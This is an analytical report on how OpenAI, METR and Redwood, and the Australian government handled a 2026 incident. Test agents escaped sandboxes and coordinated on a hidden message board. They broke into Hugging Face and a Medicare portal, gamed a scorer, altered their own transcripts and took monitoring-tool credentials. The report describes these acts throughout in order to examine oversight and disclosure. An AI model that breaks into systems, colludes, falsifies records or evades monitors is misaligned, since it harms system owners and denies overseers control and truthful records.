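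The company publicly disclosed the intrusion three days after the last recorded action. It advised users to replace their access tokens while it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It later concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a related one.

Hugging Face responded much faster than OpenAI. The attacker was active inside Hugging Face's systems for less than two and a half days, while OpenAI took eleven and a half days to detect anything after agents got back online. But the comparison favours Hugging Face, because an intruder in live systems is plainly an emergency, whereas OpenAI had to notice that an authorised test had become dangerous. Hugging Face's account is also a review of its own response, and OpenAI contributed to it.

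### The promised changes

OpenAI's August documents include several changes to how it will respond next time. Not all of them were ready.

| Change | Status in August 2026 | Delay it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Severity levels that require escalation, for example when agents try to leave their sandbox or coordinate without permission | In development | Recognition |
| Clearer rules on which teams respond and who decides to pause, isolate, notify or restart | Promised | Authority to stop |
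| Round-the-clock paging for the most serious alerts, with a pause expected unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | In use | Recognition and authority |
| A tool for halting tests across the company by type of agent or task | In development | Containment |
| Automatic termination if nobody answers a page within a short period | In development | Containment |

The 30-minute rule is the most important because it requires a responder to have a reason to continue a test, whereas on 27 June a responder apparently needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something. If the alert of 19 July had counted as most serious, the test would have stopped by about 13:03, well before the agents had read the 956 secrets.

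The rule would have been less certain to help in June, because it lets staff continue if they conclude that an alert is a false alarm. The June scanning was real, but the staff seem to have considered it acceptable behaviour for the test. OpenAI will need to make clear that when agents have left their sandbox, staff cannot dismiss an alert as false on the grounds that the agents are only doing what the test asks.

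Automatic termination would matter most at weekends and at night. It would also stop some harmless work, and if that happened often, researchers would press for less sensitive monitors. The system also has to be inaccessible to the agents, because agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool on 19 July.

The rules on restarting tests deserve as much attention as the rules on stopping them. OpenAI stopped its tests on 5 July and then resumed them too soon, and none of the paging rules would have prevented that. If a named person had been required to hear from every team that had seen something odd before approving the restart, that person might have learned about the message board.

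### Outside inquiries

OpenAI had not finished reviewing its own processes in August. Redwood Research lists the company's investigation process and planned remedies as outside the scope of the independent investigation. Politicians and prosecutors have asked some of the questions this leaves unanswered.

On 10 September, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI. According to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate queries from members of both parties.

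Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless". Recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and taking it anyway. If leaders did not know about the message board, the charge is weak for 27 June, when on-call staff gave the advice. It is stronger for 7 July, because by then responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service. Messages and logs from those two days would show who knew what.

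Hawley then chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September. It ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents, while Hawley concentrated on liability. He was proposing a law that would make companies liable for harm done by agents they had designed recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Such a law would give companies a reason to stop a suspicious test sooner, but it might also discourage staff from recording doubts that a later reviewer would need to see.

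California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, a Turkish news report, he argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment with too little supervision. What OpenAI knew before the attack will therefore be central to the case.

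SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News, says the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true and dozens of the incidents happened before the weekend of 27 June, OpenAI's leaders had more reason to distrust the sandboxes. But if almost all of those incidents ended harmlessly, the staff on call on 27 June had some reason to expect the same outcome. A reviewer would need the date and outcome of each incident.

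## The METR and Redwood investigation: how independent it was

The three outside investigators of the July break-in published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research and worked under contract to METR. According to Fortune, their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

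The report does not assess whether OpenAI responded quickly enough or in proportion to the risk, because the terms agreed on 29 July excluded the company's handling of the incident and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigation is still useful for reviewing a response because it shows how much access and freedom an AI company has given outsiders after a serious incident, and how far a reviewer can trust the records.

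### Three visits

OpenAI first planned one two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice. The investigators worked mainly from transcripts, which are stored records of agents' runs, including their actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Material | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 280 selected transcripts; a full copy of the message board, late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
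| 5–6 August | Much the same material, with more time to study it | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, and proof that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set | A nearly complete record of 7–13 July |

The copy of the message board had about 1.2 million relevant entries. Most were fragments of files, and the investigators pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long.

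OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them.

The investigators asked for broader data on 3 August but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying that the full data would take a long time to reconstruct. On 7 August the investigators submitted a draft stating that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity, and within a week OpenAI had collected a larger set of data. This sequence suggests that the investigators' freedom to publish the limits of their data gave them some leverage.

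The third visit changed the findings considerably, because Greenblatt and his colleagues discovered that agents had altered some of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed the alterations.

### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

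The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers to the test, as early accounts had said. By the time of the attack, the agents already had a way to produce answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

Some of the findings are relevant to the response, although none of the agreed questions covered it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process probably ended these runs, but they do not know what it was. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so its containment measures may have contributed less to ending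 the attack than the timeline suggests.

A reviewer would want to know whether a person at OpenAI stopped those runs. If so, someone was handling the test a week before the date OpenAI gives for detection, and the reviewer should ask what they saw. If an automatic limit stopped the runs, it was luck that they ended when they did.

Several OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI had described one team noticing this behaviour, and said the observation never reached the leaders handling the July incident. The report does not establish when the other researchers learned of the behaviour. If they knew before July, the failure to pass on the warning was wider than OpenAI described.

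The company also could not have relied on its agents to report what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that briefly considered telling a human, but none did.

### The six parts of independence

| Part | Terms | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | OpenAI invited the investigators | Weak |
| Payment | No fee, but roughly $400,000 of free credits for using OpenAI's models | Fairly strong |
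| Scope | OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions | Weak |
| Access | OpenAI supplied records and widened them on request, but gave no direct access to its systems | Moderate |
| Analysis | The investigators reached their own conclusions, relying heavily on an OpenAI model | Moderate |
| Publication | The report is public, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Moderate |

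The free credits, which the investigators used to analyse the transcripts, are the least serious of the problems. They were worth about 0.6% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August it had raised in six months.

The hope of future access is a stronger influence. In a footnote, Greenblatt and his colleagues wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They said these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Few reviewers make such a candid admission, but readers cannot tell from it which passages would otherwise have been different.

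The dates OpenAI chose were reasonable for a study of the attack. They ran from 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to the internal software service, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. They would be a poor choice for a study of the response, because they leave out the warning in late May and the six days after 13 July, when OpenAI had still not noticed that anything was wrong. Platformer points out that agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters during those six days, and that what happened next was outside the investigation's scope.

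The investigators had little evidence from even the first eleven days of the official period, 26 June to 6 July. They saw one transcript from before 7 July and no message-board activity from those eleven days. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps. The alert of 27 June fell within the official period, but the investigators had almost no evidence about that weekend. This gap explains why some accounts give the period as 7 to 13 July.

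Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations, and covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was fair and its answer was useful, because ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But none of the seven questions covered OpenAI's decision to run the test, or to resume it on 7 July.

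The publication rules were better than in some earlier work. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), which examined OpenAI's safety tests on another model, includes a note that METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit the post to OpenAI for approval. In 2026 OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. They could also state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of what was missing.

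OpenAI still had a lot of influence over the text. It gave three rounds of feedback, and in response the investigators corrected errors and also changed the structure, emphasis and tone. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. Readers have to take the investigators' word that the cuts did not affect their conclusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board faced a similar restriction on non-public information.

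Working on OpenAI's premises also meant that the investigators could no longer check some details once they had left. They wrote parts of the report after leaving, and they acknowledge this limitation in several footnotes.

### Records that agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. In the cases the investigators examined, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and did not consider human readers. Every alteration they found was a small test and easy to recognise. But at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser definitions gave estimates of around half.

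The agents under investigation had changed the recording, and a false entry can look just like a true one. Microsoft's missing logs were a different problem, because everyone could see that they were missing. Reviewers in the older cases also had to worry about witnesses with poor memories or something to hide, but they could usually check what people said against instruments and recordings.

The investigators ran several checks.

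| Check | Result | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them | Found the agent for 99 and the exact action for 93 | Activity by agents that never posted on this board |
| Search for altered entries in all transcripts | At least 96 transcripts affected | Alterations skilful enough to leave no sign |
| Search for edits and deletions on the board | Attempts, but no successes | Changes made after 13 July |
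| Compare 20 estimated times with OpenAI's exact records | Accurate to within a few minutes | Errors of hours in parts of transcripts with few known times |

The first check is good evidence that the final set was nearly complete. One failure in 100 is consistent with up to about 5% of messages coming from agents outside the set, so the sample alone doesn't quite support the investigators' figure of "well over 95%" coverage. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. Allowing for that, the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board from 7 to 13 July.

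That is plenty for describing how the agents behaved as a group. It would be less useful for settling whether one event happened, such as a particular agent copying a particular file, because the answer could be in the missing tenth.

The search for altered entries is harder to interpret, since it could find only alterations that left some trace. Greenblatt and his colleagues argued that there is a large gap between the crude tests they found and tampering that removes all evidence of itself, and that they would have expected to see some cases in between. This argument is sensible, but it is weakened by the fact that the search is known to have missed alterations, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

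OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, when agents already had administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the copy in any important way, because the agents had little reason to. But the investigators had no transcripts from those last days and could not rule it out.

The obvious remedy is to store records where agents cannot reach them. METR argued in October that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as critical to security. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal, had recommended that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give these records to investigators on request. After July, investigators also need evidence that the logs are genuine, such as a second copy on a separate system.

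A review of the response would depend less on transcripts, because its main evidence would be staff messages, alert histories and approvals. The reviewer would still have to confirm that the alert histories had not been altered, because agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool on 19 July.

### Analysis by a model that took part

The investigators could not read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators then checked selected parts by hand. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model.

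Greenblatt and his colleagues described three dangers. The first was ordinary error. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data. Both mistakes went unnoticed for some time.

The second danger was bias, because Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face and gave the change an innocent-looking description. The summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

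The third concern was that Sol might have deliberately deceived the investigators. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was forbidden, and it might have done so again while reading their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

The investigators adjusted their instructions to the analysis agents and got somewhat better results. They also pointed out, correctly, that the study would have been impossible in the time available without AI. But a model from another developer could in principle have analysed a sample of the same transcripts, and people who had not seen Sol's summaries could have read a smaller sample in full. Large disagreements would have shown where Sol was unreliable. Forum readers asked whether OpenAI had allowed other models, and the report does not make this clear. OpenAI might have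 worried about sending its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have avoided this by running an openly available model, like the one Hugging Face used, on its own machines.

The investigators also could not run the main model involved. OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a defensible way to contain the model, but it prevented anyone from testing how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances. Companies could reduce this conflict between containment and investigation by planning a secure setting where investigators can run a dangerous model after the company has withdrawn it from all other use.

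### Criticism and defence

Some of the sharpest criticism appeared in comments on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One commenter thought the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and warned that relying on the same model would fail catastrophically if AI systems were scheming together. Another praised the investigators' work but wrote that OpenAI's editorial control meant the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". This commenter wanted a neutral party to have the same access and editorial freedom as the NTSB, and favoured a law requiring this after sufficiently severe incidents.

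A third commenter argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they learned that the agents had begun coordinating before the period the investigators could study. Another reader added that METR had some bargaining power because the companies had already announced the assessment.

The defence is that OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own investigation was still going on, including to unredacted transcripts, and agreed to most of their later requests for data. Greenblatt and his colleagues called this an excellent precedent. A LessWrong commenter who accepted the limitations still thought the result much better than having only OpenAI's account.

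On the evidence now available, the investigators would have been wrong to withdraw. Withdrawing would have embarrassed OpenAI, but the public might never have learned that agents altered their transcripts, and OpenAI did widen access when the investigators pressed for it. The claim that the report is not independent "in any sense" goes too far, because the investigators published findings that reflect badly on OpenAI's models and tests. The objection to the scope is stronger, because investigators can be entirely frank about the agents and still leave the managers' decisions unexamined if their questions don't cover those decisions.

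The precedent also depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Common Dreams quotes two writers, Arnold and Llerena, who noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. The NTSB controls its own investigations, even though manufacturers take part in them, whereas OpenAI controlled the process here. A company with more to hide could decline to invite any investigators.

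### What METR wanted

METR had set out its own standard on 28 July, a day before its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder describes it as two groups of questions. The first covers the extent and nature of the misbehaviour, including whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers its causes: whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the cause.

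The August investigation fell well short of the access that METR thought such work would need.

| METR's proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
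| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes | Outside the scope |

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner. The August report fits the description of a narrower investigation. It took four weeks from agreement to publication, about as long as Annex 13 allows for a preliminary report on an air accident.

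Even a full investigation that followed METR's plan would not assess the staff's decisions, such as resuming the tests on 7 July. Someone reviewing the response would have to interview the people who made those decisions and read the records from each date. There is probably far less material in these records than in 1,300 transcripts, so the review might take fewer days and need much less help from AI.

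In May 2026 METR published a study of 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping their test environments. OpenAI was one of four companies that contributed models and private information to the study, so some people there had good reason to take sandbox escapes seriously a month before the alert of 27 June. A reviewer would still have to find out whether anyone had told the staff on call.

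### Who has judged the response

In July, OpenAI said it was working on its own review with external advisers and under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The committee is part of OpenAI's board, so it has the authority to question the company's managers, but it also belongs to the organisation under review. The advisers may be more detached, but their value to the public depends on whether they can publish a disagreement with the company.

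In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. This is useful evidence about how well OpenAI might detect the next incident, and it shows that METR will publish unwelcome findings about a company whose cooperation it needs, but it does not settle whether OpenAI's staff acted reasonably in June and July. Senator Hawley's inquiry and California's lawsuit come closer to addressing that question, but a senator and a prosecutor are looking for fault, while someone reviewing the response must be equally ready to find none.

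## The Australian Medicare portal: 84 days from breach to notification

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched its records for other organisations that its agents had entered without permission. In August it found that an agent had broken into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September. Two weeks later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public. He criticised OpenAI for waiting so long, but his own government had also been slow to pass on the news.

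The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, holds aggregate figures for researchers. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it got into the server, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that, according to Australian officials, the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims.

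### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled those messages in parliament on 23 November.

| Stage | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows about the breach | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 11 August | 10 September | 30 days |
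| OpenAI's email sits unread at Services Australia | 10 September, 02:42 | 11 September, 14:12 | 35½ hours |
| Services Australia checks the report | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office does not yet know | 15 September | 19 September | 4 days |
| The government prepares to tell the public | 19 September | 24 September | 5 days |

The usual figure of 84 days is measured from an American date to an Australian one. In Australian time, the agent gained access at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, so the true interval was just under 83 days. Sources also differ by a day on when the incident was discovered. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 11 August, while the tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but neither difference affects the judgement.

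### The 54 days before discovery

OpenAI began searching earlier runs only after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. So nobody was looking for this kind of breach for about 32 days, and the search then took up to 22 days to find this one.

Those 22 days are easy to defend. OpenAI described the search as covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and an agent breaking into a statistics website can look a lot like an agent doing its research. By early October the company was using about 7,000 specialised chips to review around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, but those figures do not show how much it spent on the search in early August. A reviewer would also want to know whether staff had searched first for visits to government and hospital websites, which would have been an easy way to find the most serious cases early.

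The 32 days before the search are harder to excuse. OpenAI says, as it did of the July attack, that its current monitoring would have caught the activity, and the same doubts apply. It also made a simpler change: it blocked live internet access in these research environments and gave models stored copies of web pages instead. An agent reading a stored page has no live server to break into. The test would have lost some up-to-date information, but it was based on published health statistics and could probably have done without it.

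Whether OpenAI should have made the change before June depends on what it knew. The team that saw an agent go online without permission in late May had evidence that models would get around restrictions. But the model in the Medicare case was allowed to use the web, so that evidence was a less direct warning about it than about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### The 30 days before the email

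OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to the organisations affected. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that it should have gone through channels that would reach several parts of the government.

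OpenAI's notice was inaccurate even after a month of checking. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. This was one of the most useful facts to give Services Australia, because an organisation needs to replace stolen credentials quickly.

The choice of inbox suggests that OpenAI's security team handled the breach as a technical matter. The team described a "security vulnerability" and wrote to an address where members of the public report software flaws. That would be a normal way for an outside researcher to report a weakness, but OpenAI's own model had used this one to enter a government system, so the company needed to tell someone with authority over the response. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh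 Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

OpenAI also had an obvious opportunity to raise the matter in person. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, about a week before the email. Nobody has shown that Altman knew about the breach. If he did, his failure to mention it is very hard to defend. Otherwise, people at OpenAI had known about an intrusion into a foreign government's system for about three weeks without telling him before he met that government's deputy prime minister.

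Kwon partly blamed the novelty of the situation. But the need to warn a system's owner existed before agents began breaking into government websites, and OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it found the evidence. Staff shortages are also a weak excuse. The company was investigating many incidents and has now notified more than 100 organisations, but it could have sent Services Australia a short preliminary warning in August.

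### Whether to notify before the facts are complete

Checking before sending a warning is easier to defend than the Medicare delay suggests. A mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, as Microsoft's early advice to British officials did in 2023. OpenAI had billions of runs to search, and without checking it could have flooded security teams with reports about ordinary browsing. Some of its agents' activity was also ambiguous. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, for example, an agent used a public mapping tool that returned technical information along with crime statistics.

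A company also has a legal reason to be cautious, since a notice may amount to admitting an unlawful intrusion. This helps explain a delay but does not justify it.

Partial information can also mislead the public. On 24 September, Marles said that the agents' dealings with three other Australian agencies appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health system and had tried and failed to get past controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*, the broadcaster ABC found that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying to get the institute's data.

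But OpenAI could not settle some of the facts alone, however long it checked. In the Victorian case, it said that whether the information should have been accessible depended on the health agency's policies. Services Australia knew better than OpenAI what its server connected to and which credentials still worked. Early notice also lets the system's owner save logs before they expire.

Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Until someone told the agency, other intruders could have used the same weakness. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This general figure may not apply to an unpublished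 flaw.

A short first notice followed by updates answers most of the objections. In the first notice, the company can name the system and the time of the activity, describe what it has confirmed, and say what it does not yet know. It can then spend another month on the details while the owner secures the system.

OpenAI came close to this approach in its next Australian case. On 29 September it learned that an agent had gathered unpublished fire statistics from the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service. After a 48-hour technical and legal review, it told officials on 1 October. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, the company said publicly only that the results it had reviewed showed no personal information, which left room for correction.

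With the same 48 hours of checking, the Medicare notice would have gone out four weeks earlier. The comparison is not quite fair, because by 29 September OpenAI was under intense public pressure over Australia. It had also taken longer to find the parks incident. If that incident happened in June, as officials believe, finding it took at least 91 days, compared with 54 for the Medicare breach.

Anthropic, a rival AI company, told the same parliamentary committee that it would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". It had found no unauthorised access by its own agents to Australian government systems, so the promise was untested there.

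### A small loss from a serious breach

Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy, and Marles said its impact was relatively minor. Both descriptions seem fair given the damage known so far, but limited damage does not make a slow response reasonable. The portal happened to hold aggregate statistics, and OpenAI had no control over that when it let the model use the internet.

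Under the proportionality test, a warning can be worthwhile even when the likely loss is small. In a hypothetical case, another intruder has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the same flaw on any given day, and would cause $1 million of damage. Over 30 days, the chance is about 3% and the expected loss about $30,000. A prompt warning that prevented half of that loss would save $15,000. If handling each warning cost the two organisations $5,000 in total, sending warnings would be worthwhile as long as at least one in three proved genuine. A company with a very unreliable search should therefore do some checking first, but it would rarely need a month to be confident that a warning had a one in three chance of being genuine.

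The government brought in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, for a forensic examination, and set up a taskforce and a review. The forensic work was proportionate, even if the investigation can look excessive beside the loss of some statistics, because an outsider had taken credentials and written files on a server whose owner had noticed nothing. Gallagher also asked for the portal's data to move to a newer government platform, a modest step that would make the same breach less likely.

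New laws would have to be justified by the risk of a more serious breach, since one minor breach would hardly warrant a new regulator. A similar agent could enter a system with private medical records, and the Medicare case showed that neither the company nor the government would necessarily notice.

### Fourteen days inside the government

Services Australia described the inbox check on 11 September as a "daily sweep". A daily check should normally have found an email from the early hours of 10 September later that day. OpenAI's choice of address made a delay more likely, but the agency had invited the public to report security problems to that address.

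The cybersecurity team began assessing the email on Friday afternoon and started what it called "initial validation" on Monday. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, and OpenAI had reported that a model had already got into the server, which was more urgent than a theoretical flaw. A reviewer should therefore ask why validation apparently did not begin over the weekend.

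The agency did better on Monday, when it began repairs and strengthened its security before it had finished confirming the problem. Analysts kept working overnight, and by Tuesday they had confirmed the flaw with help from the agency's own testers. Services Australia told ASD the same day.

The next four days are harder to explain. The tabled documents show that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. By then ASD had known for four days. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC, adds that a minister was briefed before the prime minister. The delay may have occurred because officials were unsure who should pass on the news, or because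 they judged that a breach of public statistics was not urgent.

The last five days were probably reasonable, since the government had to work out what had happened and what to tell the public. But OpenAI's reason for waiting was similar, and messages in the tabled documents show staff worrying that the company might announce the breach before the government was ready.

A 2024 audit had already found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cybersecurity incidents were only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The audit's recommendations included clearer responsibilities and time limits for investigations, FST's *National audit exposes cyber security failings among Govt entities* reports. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) recorded that Services Australia had agreed to ten recommendations.

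IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes a later audit, which found that in two consecutive financial years the agency had missed a 30-day legal limit for assessing possible data breaches. Between July 2019 and June 2025, it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches on time. These problems concerned personal data and do not prove that the agency mishandled OpenAI's email, but they give a reviewer good reason to check whether it had carried out the recommendations by September 2026 and had enough staff to do so.

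### The government's review of itself

The government published the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a "rapid review" on 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement. The review was to examine whether existing laws, responsibilities and ways of sharing information were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI. It would also cover the government's preparedness and its response to the incident, what AI companies should report, and whether existing penalties were strong enough.

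The terms included no deadline or commitment to publish, and gave the reviewers no special power to demand evidence from OpenAI. The department led the work with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The Office of AI also took part.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, 47 days after it published the terms. Bot Mutiny gives details of three.

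- Recommendation 3 was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed times.
- Recommendation 4 was to explore ways of encouraging timely reports, including reports of near misses, such as legal protection for AI developers that disclose them.
- Recommendation 8 was to consider changes to criminal law, possibly including an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model.

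Other recommendations addressed the government's own weaknesses, calling for clearer rules on how agencies report incidents to more senior officials, better response procedures, and the isolation or closure of systems that do not need to be online. Albanese also promised a new AI safety regulator, and the government planned to introduce legislation in 2027.

These measures are sensible. A reporting deadline would address OpenAI's 30-day delay, and legal protection might make companies less afraid to send incomplete information. But accepting a recommendation to "consider" them does not commit the government to adopting them.

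The government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers thought four days was too long to check the email, why the prime minister's office learned so late, or whether anyone had ignored the earlier audit. They also cannot check whether the recommendations follow from the evidence. Ministers publicly called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but published no comparable verdict on Services Australia.

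The review lacked most of the independence needed to judge the government's response. Services Australia helped run it, although its own handling was in question. ASD's role was also in question, because it knew about the breach for four days before the coordinator did. The lead department serves the prime minister, who had publicly condemned OpenAI's notification before the review began. The government was also trying to attract AI investment, which gave it a reason not to be too hard on OpenAI.

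It made sense to involve these agencies because their staff knew the systems and had the records. Under an arrangement like the NTSB's party system, Services Australia could have supplied evidence and corrected factual errors while someone outside the chain judged its response. The terms of reference did not separate these roles.

Secrecy may also have been justified for some of the findings. A detailed account of weaknesses in government systems could help an intruder, but a timeline of when officials opened and forwarded emails would be much less sensitive. Gallagher released much of that timeline 13 days after the government accepted the recommendations.

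### Parliament as an outside check

The parliamentary hearing and the tabled documents filled some of the gaps.

| Source | Who controlled it | Main contribution | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid review | The prime minister's department, with other agencies | Proposed changes to laws and procedures | No published findings |
| Hearing of 6 October | A parliamentary committee | OpenAI's reason for waiting | Little detail about who made the decision |
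| Tabled documents | Gallagher, after a senator's request | Dates and messages from inside the government | OpenAI's internal discussions |

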